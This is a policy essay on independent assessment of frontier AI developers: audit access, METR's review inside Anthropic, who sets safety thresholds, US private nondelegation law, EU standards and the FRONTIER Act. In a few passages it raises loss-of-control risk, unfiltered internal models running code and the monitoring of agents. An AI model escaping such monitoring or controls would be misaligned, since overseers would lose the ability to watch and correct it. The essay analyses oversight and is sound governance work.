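Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading companies. They very loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even at $5 million a year each, audits of five developers would cost only a quarter of the budget that the draft federal act implies for CAISI. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Transluce, Fathom and the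 insurer AIUC, which already assess AI systems or promote such assessments, so they know the field but also have an interest in its growth.

Brundage and colleagues' best argument for deeper access is that an assessor can judge a model correctly and still miss dangers elsewhere in the company. Suppose Northgate correctly finds that the public version of Lark-3 refuses to help with cyberattacks. Larkfield's engineers might use another version internally without the safety filter, and let it run code on the company's own machines. A thief might copy the model weights and remove the safeguards. Northgate's test would reveal neither danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decisions.

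The access an evaluator needs depends on the danger being assessed. To test whether Lark-3 can help a novice grow a virus, Northgate might need only the model with its filter turned off, a laboratory protocol and some volunteers. To judge whether Larkfield could lose control of agents on its own network, Northgate would need access to the network's logs, the monitoring system and the staff who respond to alarms. A law that required "appropriate access" without specifying what that means for particular dangers would leave much of this to negotiation.

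In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers also decided when to invite evaluators in. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, described how its members used outside assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own.

METR's September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1 was limited. METR had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Such a review can catch an obvious mistake, but a developer could probably hide something from it.

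Some access has been much deeper. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share their conclusions. The arrangement is an improvement, but Anthropic can end it.

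### METR inside Anthropic

METR's first major study under this kind of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before the company has suitable safeguards. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

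METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

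In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97. Without access to the private version, a reader could not have known how close to twofold the company thought the speed-up was.

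METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose how to measure it and made the first judgment. An outside party with access to the private data could at least tell the public that this judgment was open to dispute.

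The public still could not check METR's reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

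Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. There is a good safety reason for this, since a public guide to faster AI research could make the problem worse, but there is also a good commercial reason, and readers can't tell which mattered more for any given redaction.

Sending the full report to officials with suitable clearances would avoid much of this conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. But officials would need to understand the evidence well enough to challenge it, so government would still need its own experts even with private assessors.

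Access also narrowed during the study. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues include records of how a company divides its computing power in the access they propose for level 2. If Larkfield promised in its framework to use a tenth of its computing power for safety, an assessor would need these records to tell whether it had kept the promise.

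METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures make METR's findings more credible, but a legal right of access would protect assessors better than their willingness to complain does.

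### Whether the tests can support a threshold

Even with this much access, METR's results would be hard to turn into a certificate. Suppose a law required extra safeguards at any company whose models were improving at least twice as fast as before. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold, but its confidence interval extends well above it. Anthropic would fail if it had to prove that its rate was below two and pass if METR had to prove that the rate was at least two, so the result would depend more on who had the burden of proof than on METR's findings.

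METR's estimate also depends on which models it compares. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested the drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. On many of the benchmarks, the best models also score so near the maximum that the tests can't show much further progress.

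The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, thinks problems like these make it too early to license private assessors. In its August letter opposing California's SB 813, BSA (2026) objected that the state was creating a way to designate IVOs before deciding which uses of AI needed outside verification or what an audit should examine. It also said the bill set few minimum qualifications. An applicant would not have to show experience assessing AI, a record of successful work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts might still treat designation as a mark of quality.

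Hadfield also sees a lack of tests but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Asked why government should license private assessors instead of funding CAISI, Hadfield answers, "Because the tests don't exist yet." Hadfield expects a licensed market to attract the money and talent to build the tests, as in the regulatory markets proposal.

Hadfield has a good argument for investing in measurement, but not for certifying models against thresholds that nobody can yet measure. Government could also pay for the research through grants, without giving the recipients power over who gets a certificate. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would let CAISI fund private and academic groups that develop tests.

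BSA's objection is much stronger for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits. California could designate an IVO to judge adequacy only for dangers where the IVO has shown that its methods work. Northgate might qualify to test for cyber misuse but not for loss of control. Strictly requiring a long track record would help less, because the field is so new that only a handful of groups could meet the requirement.

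BSA would prefer companies to run risk management programs and assess the impact of their own systems. Those practices are useful but not enough, because they leave the developer judging itself. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report showed that Anthropic had missed serious weaknesses in its own published reasoning.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more worried about what assessors will examine than about timing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

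A narrow test can be accurate and still mislead. In earlier guidance, CDT (2025) asked assessors to match the scope of their work to its purpose and to disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they examined. It also warned against making an assessment so specific that it crowds out broader inquiry. Under that guidance, Northgate could report that Lark-3 failed to complete 40 named cyberattacks in three weeks, but should not describe the model as "safe".

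The same lack of agreed tests makes it hard for outsiders to judge government decisions. Hadfield writes that in June 2026 federal officials ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique officials had flagged was dangerous and said rival models could do the same. According to Hadfield, the government had shown almost none of its evidence.

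### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The developer's own engineers would be the best people to judge a model if skill and access were enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorized manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency can't check everything. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to this program, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

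The FAA eventually delegated to Boeing most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, including responsibility for MCAS, new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings repeatedly triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a small change to an existing system. It later increased how far the software could move the plane's horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing this change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not.

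In a Boeing simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A 2020 investigation by the House Transportation Committee found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. They had the expertise and access, but they worked for a company that wanted to avoid costly changes and extra pilot training.

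More expertise at the FAA would not have solved everything. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must tell it about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The agency must also review the assumptions behind new critical features before it can delegate that work. In 2019, the FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX.

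In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited production. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

An AI certifier such as Northgate would have one important advantage over Boeing's delegates, because it would not work for the company it was judging. But it would usually know less about the product, and could miss a change that Larkfield did not report. Requiring developers to report changes would help, as a similar duty now does in aviation.

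The FAA could take work back from Boeing because it still had inspectors who knew how to do it. A government that licensed private AI assessors but kept no testers of its own could not do the same. If the government lost confidence in Northgate, it would have to find another private assessor, accept Larkfield's own results, or halt the release without being able to test the model.

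## Public authority and accountability when private bodies set the threshold

Northgate, the invented certifier, may know more about AI and biology than any official, but that doesn't explain why everyone else should accept its view of how safe a model must be. Most of the people at risk from Lark-3 are not Larkfield's customers and never agreed to Northgate's test. Someone who might die in an epidemic could reasonably ask why Northgate lets a model raise volunteers' scores by up to 10 points rather than 5.

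### Who gets a say

If a federal agency set that limit itself, it would normally have to publish a proposal, let anyone comment, and explain its final choice. Larkfield could challenge the rule in court, and a judge could strike it down if the agency had no rational explanation for it. If the rule turned out badly, elected politicians could replace the officials responsible.

Northgate could choose 10 points at a staff meeting. Ball puts few rules on how private bodies write their standards so that they can experiment.

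| Protection | Agency rule | Northgate's criteria, if the law adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Public input | Anyone may comment on the proposal | Northgate decides whom to consult |
| Published reasons | The agency must explain its choice and answer significant comments | Northgate decides what to explain |
| Right of appeal | People the rule harms can usually go to court | Larkfield can complain or choose another certifier; the public can do neither |
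| Someone answerable for mistakes | Officials answer to elected politicians, but government rarely pays damages for a bad rule | Northgate can lose customers or its licence, and victims may be able to sue it |

The agency does better on the first three protections, but not clearly on the last. American governments have broad immunity from lawsuits for damages over policy choices, so Ruth Calder, the patient hurt in the hospital attack, probably could not collect damages from an agency that set a weak limit. Northgate would have no such immunity unless a legislature granted it.

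Private bodies can adopt many of a government agency's procedures. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, requires them to allow open participation, balance competing interests and hear appeals. A legislature could license only certifiers that follow similar rules, though their thresholds would then take longer to change.

Good procedures do not settle which decisions a private body should make. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers, not IVOs, should decide which risks call for regulation, taking into account how severe and reversible a harm is, how many vulnerable people it affects, and whether existing oversight can deal with it. Northgate's 10-point limit shows how hard this division is to maintain, because this seemingly technical setting also determines how much extra danger the public must accept.

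### American limits on private lawmaking

The US Constitution limits Congress's power to hand such decisions to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for other companies. The Court objected to giving this power to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors. A law that let Larkfield and Castell write binding rules for their rival Dunmore would raise the same problem.

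Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised system. The federal government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains that boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. Under the resulting rule, which courts now call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help carry out federal law only if it is subordinate to a public agency that supervises it.

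The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a nonprofit that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy program. The Court found the nonprofit "broadly subordinate" to the commission because it has to follow the commission's rules and anyone it wrongs can ask the commission to decide the matter afresh.

The hardest recent cases are about horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute and its own rules, even if it thought the proposal unwise. When people objected to a horseshoe rule, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy choice.

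The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to repeal, add to or modify the Authority's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have since accepted the rulemaking system because the FTC now has the final say over what the rules require. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the Sixth Circuit as saying that a private body may aid an agency but may not create the law.

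The two courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, search their premises, fine them and sue them. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026 that these powers were unconstitutional because the Authority could use them "without the FTC's say-so". The FTC can review a penalty later, but the penalty takes effect in the meantime unless the FTC or one of its judges pauses it.

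Duncan describes a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer. They accepted that the veterinarian had bought the substance long before the ban and forgotten it, but still imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month suspension from practice. An FTC judge upheld the penalty and the commission declined to review it. Duncan compares the system to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop drivers and issue speeding tickets. The enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law even if the police later reviewed every fine.

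The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC controls the rules for searches, subpoenas and hearings in advance, and can later decide any penalty afresh. Sauer and colleagues defend this view with the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority reviews a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion.

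*Consumers' Research* gives the Sixth Circuit the stronger support, because the Supreme Court relied on the same combination of rules in advance and review afterwards. But the nonprofit in that case helped run a subsidy program, and the case did not involve searches of anyone's property. Later review can correct a mistaken payment more completely than it can undo a search or restore months of lost work.

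A similar concern arose over the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before any review could help it. The court let FINRA continue its case against Alpine. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

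Several parties have asked the Supreme Court to settle the horseracing dispute. In May, State of Oklahoma (2026) asked it to rule against both the Authority's rulemaking and enforcement powers. In August, the federal government and the Authority each asked it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. Gulf Coast Racing, a racetrack company, argues that Congress should have followed the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers when it empowered the Authority. In September, Supreme Court Report, which tracks the Court's cases, estimated a 28 percent chance that the justices would hear that argument.

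### Voluntary, mandatory and approved thresholds

These rulings mainly limit Congress. State legislatures must still respect due process, and some state constitutions impose their own limits. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down powers that the state had given to a private foundation set up to fight a cotton pest. A design that would be risky in a federal law might therefore be upheld in California, or the reverse.

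A voluntary threshold is the easiest to defend because Northgate uses no government power when it publishes criteria and sells certificates. A threshold is harder to defend if a certificate takes away someone else's rights. Under Ball's proposal, Larkfield chooses to join, but Calder, who made no such choice, loses her claim over a criminal's misuse of Lark-3 because Larkfield met a private standard.

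Ball would keep the supervising commission's powers narrow to guard against political interference and mission creep, so the commission could not change Northgate's 10-point limit. If Congress adopted this plan, Calder's lawyers could argue that the commission was as weak as the FTC was under the original horseracing law. Larkfield's lawyers would answer that Congress itself had decided to limit lawsuits, and that Northgate only determined which developers met the condition. It is unclear who would win, but calling the scheme voluntary would not settle the matter.

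A mandatory federal threshold would be much more legally vulnerable if private bodies alone could write and change it. To satisfy both circuits, Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would need a public agency that could change the private regulators' requirements if it disagreed with them. Under the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the agency would also have to control investigations and penalties. Illinois avoids that difficulty by letting the private auditor report a breach while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

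A legislature might instead require developers to meet an existing private standard. If the law names the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001, legislators have chosen that text, even though a private body wrote it. If the law names the standard "as revised from time to time", the standards body can change developers' legal duties without another vote. For example, a law that always required the latest version of AIUC-1 would let a company that sells AI insurance change those duties every quarter.

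Requiring an agency to approve the threshold is the safest of these designs, provided the agency can reject or alter it on policy grounds. Early versions of SB 813 would not have met that condition, because they barred the attorney general, and later a state commission, from modifying a certifier's plan. A federal law with the same restriction would closely resemble the horseracing law that the Fifth Circuit struck down in 2022.

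Legal authority also does little good if officials can't judge what they are approving. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a proposed racing rule. If an agency with three AI specialists had 60 days to review Northgate's biological tests, it might approve them mainly because it had no basis for objecting. Northgate would then have chosen the threshold, even though the agency formally approved it.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

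The two-tier draft of SB 813 avoided private lawmaking by having a state commission write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected because the draft did not say whether the commission had to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act. That law normally requires public notice, a comment period and a record supporting each rule, and it allows court challenges.

In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber also asked whether the standards were meant as advice, unofficial benchmarks, or conditions for complying with other laws. If companies would feel pressure to follow them, the Chamber wanted the usual safeguards to apply, and it warned that the state might create "quasi-regulatory standards" without those safeguards.

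Suppose the commission recommended at least 100 attempts to make a model write malicious code, and Larkfield made 40. No law would require the other 60, but Calder's lawyers could use the recommendation to persuade a jury that Larkfield had been careless. Larkfield might never have had a formal chance to argue that 40 well-designed attempts were better. Calder would have the same complaint about a recommendation of only 20 if Larkfield cited it in its defense.

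Supporters of the bill gave a partial reply, saying that the standards would be public and easy to revise. The commission would have had to publish each standard with its latest revision date, the kind of AI system it covered and any state law it applied to. Independent experts could have submitted their own advanced standards for the commission to consider. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements written into statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation", while a permanent commission could keep its standards current.

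That doesn't answer the Chamber, because an agency can revise a regulation too. Larkfield can see from the published number, 100, what the commission wants but not why, and a promise of future review gives nobody a right to challenge the number now. The July amendments even replaced a yearly review with a "regular" one, so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing collection of standards.

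The committee suggested that McNerney tie adoption of the standards to the Administrative Procedure Act, but the amended text it printed required working groups and consultation with outside bodies instead. These requirements would have brought in more expertise, but the commission would have chosen which bodies to consult, and a company or injured person would still have had no clear way to appeal.

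If the standards had only been advisory, publication and regular review would probably have been enough. The Chamber's case became much stronger when the same amendments made audits under those standards relevant in lawsuits. Full rulemaking would have been slower, but the state could have allowed urgent revisions to take effect at once and expire unless the commission completed the normal process. Companies and the public have the same interest in how the Government Operations Agency writes its criteria for IVOs under the enacted law.

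### Private standards in European law

The European Union has used privately written standards for decades. Under many product laws, legislators set broad safety requirements and the European Commission asks private standards organizations to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard, authorities presume that products meeting it satisfy the requirements it covers. The EU AI Act uses this system too.

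The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the status of such standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). Elliott had built a youth center in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. An Irish court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the European standard for the stone, even though a private organization had written it.

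The EU court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it. But the court held that the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for purpose under the sales contract. By analogy, Larkfield could meet a European AI standard and still lose a contract dispute over a faulty model.

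If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it. Standards organizations usually charge for copies. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. The court did not decide whether copyright could protect the standards.

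The ruling helps the public see the final text of a standard, but that text may not explain why its writers rejected a stricter limit. Participation also remains a problem. Even if a standards committee is formally open to consumer groups, a large developer can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, and a small charity usually can't. The *James Elliott* judgment lets courts interpret a standard, but it is less clear how someone could get a court to strike one down for being too weak.

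The American result on access is narrower. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Public.Resource.Org could post private standards that government had incorporated into law, because its noncommercial copying was fair use. The ruling doesn't require a standards body to provide free copies itself. A legislature that makes a private AI threshold binding could avoid the dispute by requiring free publication from the start.

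### Breast implants and the certifier's duty to victims

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, an approval PIP needed to sell the implants in Europe. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP became insolvent the same year, and many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

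Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it would have found the fraud if it had inspected the factory without warning, tested the implants or checked PIP's purchase records. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to do any of these things, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

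The court also said the certifier's role was to protect the people who used the devices, but it left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients if it failed in its duties. French courts disagreed for years before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

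A certifier's public purpose did not automatically entitle victims to compensation. Their chances depended on the country, the evidence and what the law required the certifier to check. The EU has since tightened those requirements for medical devices, including unannounced audits at least once every five years.

An AI law could settle more of this in advance by requiring Northgate to investigate credible warnings, inspect without notice, and compensate people harmed by its own carelessness. American courts have sometimes allowed similar claims without a special law. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

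Certifiers, like developers, cannot pay for the largest harms they might be liable for. With suitable insurance, Northgate could pay Calder's $2 million, but almost nothing toward the damage from a $100 billion attack. The threat of such claims might also drive certifiers out of business or lead them to refuse the riskiest models. For catastrophes, a public body's power to dismiss a careless certifier beforehand is more useful than a right to sue it afterwards.

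### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that Americans like independent oversight, but the polls are much less clear about who should set the threshold. Kalkar and colleagues report two of these polls, but they quote only short phrases from the questions and give no sample sizes.

| Poll | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | About 90 percent support guardrails for AI | Quinnipiac University |
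| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | 86 percent favor requiring "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if AI develops more slowly | Quinnipiac University |
| Fathom, 2025 | 56 percent trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails | Fathom |
| Fathom, 2025 | 67 percent have a positive impression of IVOs | Fathom |
| Fathom, 2025 | 70 percent call IVOs "an important first step" for AI safety governance | Fathom |

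The 86 percent result is the most useful because the statement mentions a trade-off. The result supports making safety standards mandatory. But "independent" could mean independent of developers, of politicians or of both, so people could agree with the statement whether they wanted a federal agency or Northgate to write the standards.

Fathom's results warrant more caution because it has an interest in IVOs. Few people had heard of IVOs in 2025, so respondents' impressions probably depended heavily on how the survey described them. It is also easy to agree that something is "an important first step," since agreeing doesn't commit anyone to a view of what should follow.

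A better poll would describe one danger and ask who should decide how much of it to allow. The choices could be an elected legislature, a government agency, a private certifier, or a private certifier whose threshold an agency must approve. Pollsters could then tell respondents that the developer chooses and pays the certifier, and count how many change their answer.

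## Laws that combine a duty with outside assessment

A law can require outside assessment and still let a private body set much of the threshold. Under such a law, Larkfield would have to let Northgate assess it, and Northgate would decide much of what Larkfield's safeguards had to achieve.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would take this approach with the largest developers, requiring them to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The European Union sets duties in law and has outside experts or standards bodies spell out a recognized way to meet them. For some high-risk AI systems, it also requires a check by a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved. Anthropic has proposed testing before release, with a power to block unsafe models. The White House Accord also involves outside auditors but creates no legal duty.

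| Task | FRONTIER Act, largest developers | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | White House Accord | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Congress | EU legislators | EU legislators | The companies and the president | Congress |
| Setting the threshold | IVO, in a plan that a federal official approves | Developer, though the Commission can reject its judgment | Mostly standards bodies | Each company | Federal testing center |
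| Licensing the assessor | Federal official | Nobody | National authority | Nobody | Government, presumably |
| Choosing the assessor | Developer | Developer | Usually the provider | Company | Developer |
| Paying | Developer | Developer | Provider | Company | Developer, presumably |
| Assessing | IVO, plus a compliance auditor | Developer and outside evaluators, then the Commission | Provider itself in most cases; notified body in some | Internal team, then outside auditor | Outside evaluator |
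| Enforcing | Attorneys general; Secretary of Commerce in emergencies | Commission | National authorities | Nobody | Government, by blocking or reversing a release |
| Compensating victims | Developer, if a court finds it liable; the IVO is almost immune | Developer, under national law | Provider, under national law | Company, under ordinary law | Developer, under ordinary law |

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

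Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. It went to two House committees and was still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It divides these companies into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

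| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties added | Outside check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yearly compliance audit |
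| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Give an IVO access and answer its recommendations | Continuing adequacy assessment |

The bill would close two gaps in the state laws. First, a court could fine a start-up with huge investment and almost no sales up to $1 million for each day it illegally hid a critical incident. The main penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois don't apply to such a company. It would still avoid the bill's framework and audit requirements, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending. Second, the bill counts the loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, so the July attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

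A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. If researchers found a way to train a model as capable as Lark-3 with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois model, but it checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. The Under Secretary would also have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and could use them to rule out weak promises. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), frameworks must meet those minimums, although the clause that creates the framework duty doesn't mention them. The summary also calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would give developers some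 basis for challenging a demanding rule.

### Changes from the June draft

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under the draft, CAISI, the existing federal testing center, would have licensed the IVOs, which would have audited and assessed large developers twice a year. The draft set the revenue threshold at $500 million. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

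The July bill keeps the adequacy assessment only for the very large tier. A large developer needs only the compliance audit, which any competent auditor without a financial interest in the company can do. This saves mid-sized companies money, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Dunmore, the careless company in the earlier example, could sell $4 billion of AI services over three years without an IVO ever judging its safeguards.

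The sponsors also left out a section protecting whistleblowers, which is listed in the table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Restoring it would strengthen the bill, because an employee may be the only person who knows that Larkfield withheld something from its assessor.

### How an IVO would work with a developer

Suppose Larkfield is in the very large tier and hires Northgate, which the Under Secretary has licensed. Northgate can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including those Larkfield uses only internally. It must report at least every six months.

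On March 1, Northgate sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield cannot soften it first. Northgate finds that nobody watches Larkfield's experimental agents at night and recommends round-the-clock monitoring. Larkfield has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. Northgate then has seven days to state whether that is enough. By March 31, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary its response with Northgate's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

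If Northgate concludes in May that a new version of Lark-3 has made the March findings out of date, it has seven days to report this. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce Northgate's findings. That power resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require officials to use it.

These rules would give Northgate a much stronger position than METR had at OpenAI or Anthropic. Larkfield could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could read the full version and rule on whether a redaction went too far. Larkfield would still choose and pay Northgate, and could hire Pellworth instead the following year.

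The bill does not make Larkfield wait for Northgate's approval before releasing a model. Larkfield could release Lark-4 in April and receive the first full assessment of it in September.

### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

An IVO must judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

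Suppose Lark-3 will bring $20 billion a year in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a $100 billion attack. If Northgate multiplies the damage by its probability, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of an attack is below 20 percent a year. Lark-3 would therefore pass with a 15 percent yearly chance of an attack, which hardly anyone would call acceptable. A more useful model could be even more dangerous and still pass.

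The result depends heavily on what Northgate compares Lark-3 with. If Castell already sells a model that is nearly as good, the world would lose only $1 billion a year without Lark-3, and the highest risk at which Lark-3 could pass would fall from 20 percent to 1 percent. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to use, whether Larkfield's profits count as benefits, or how to weigh gains for its customers against danger to people who never use the model.

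The benchmark can also excuse a developer from buying cheap safeguards. In the earlier example, $40 million of monitoring would prevent $100 million a year in expected harm. But Lark-3's $20 billion in benefits exceed the expected harm either way, so Larkfield passes without the monitoring. On this point, the bill's benchmark is weaker than ordinary negligence law, under which a court applying a duty of reasonable care would ask whether Larkfield should have bought it.

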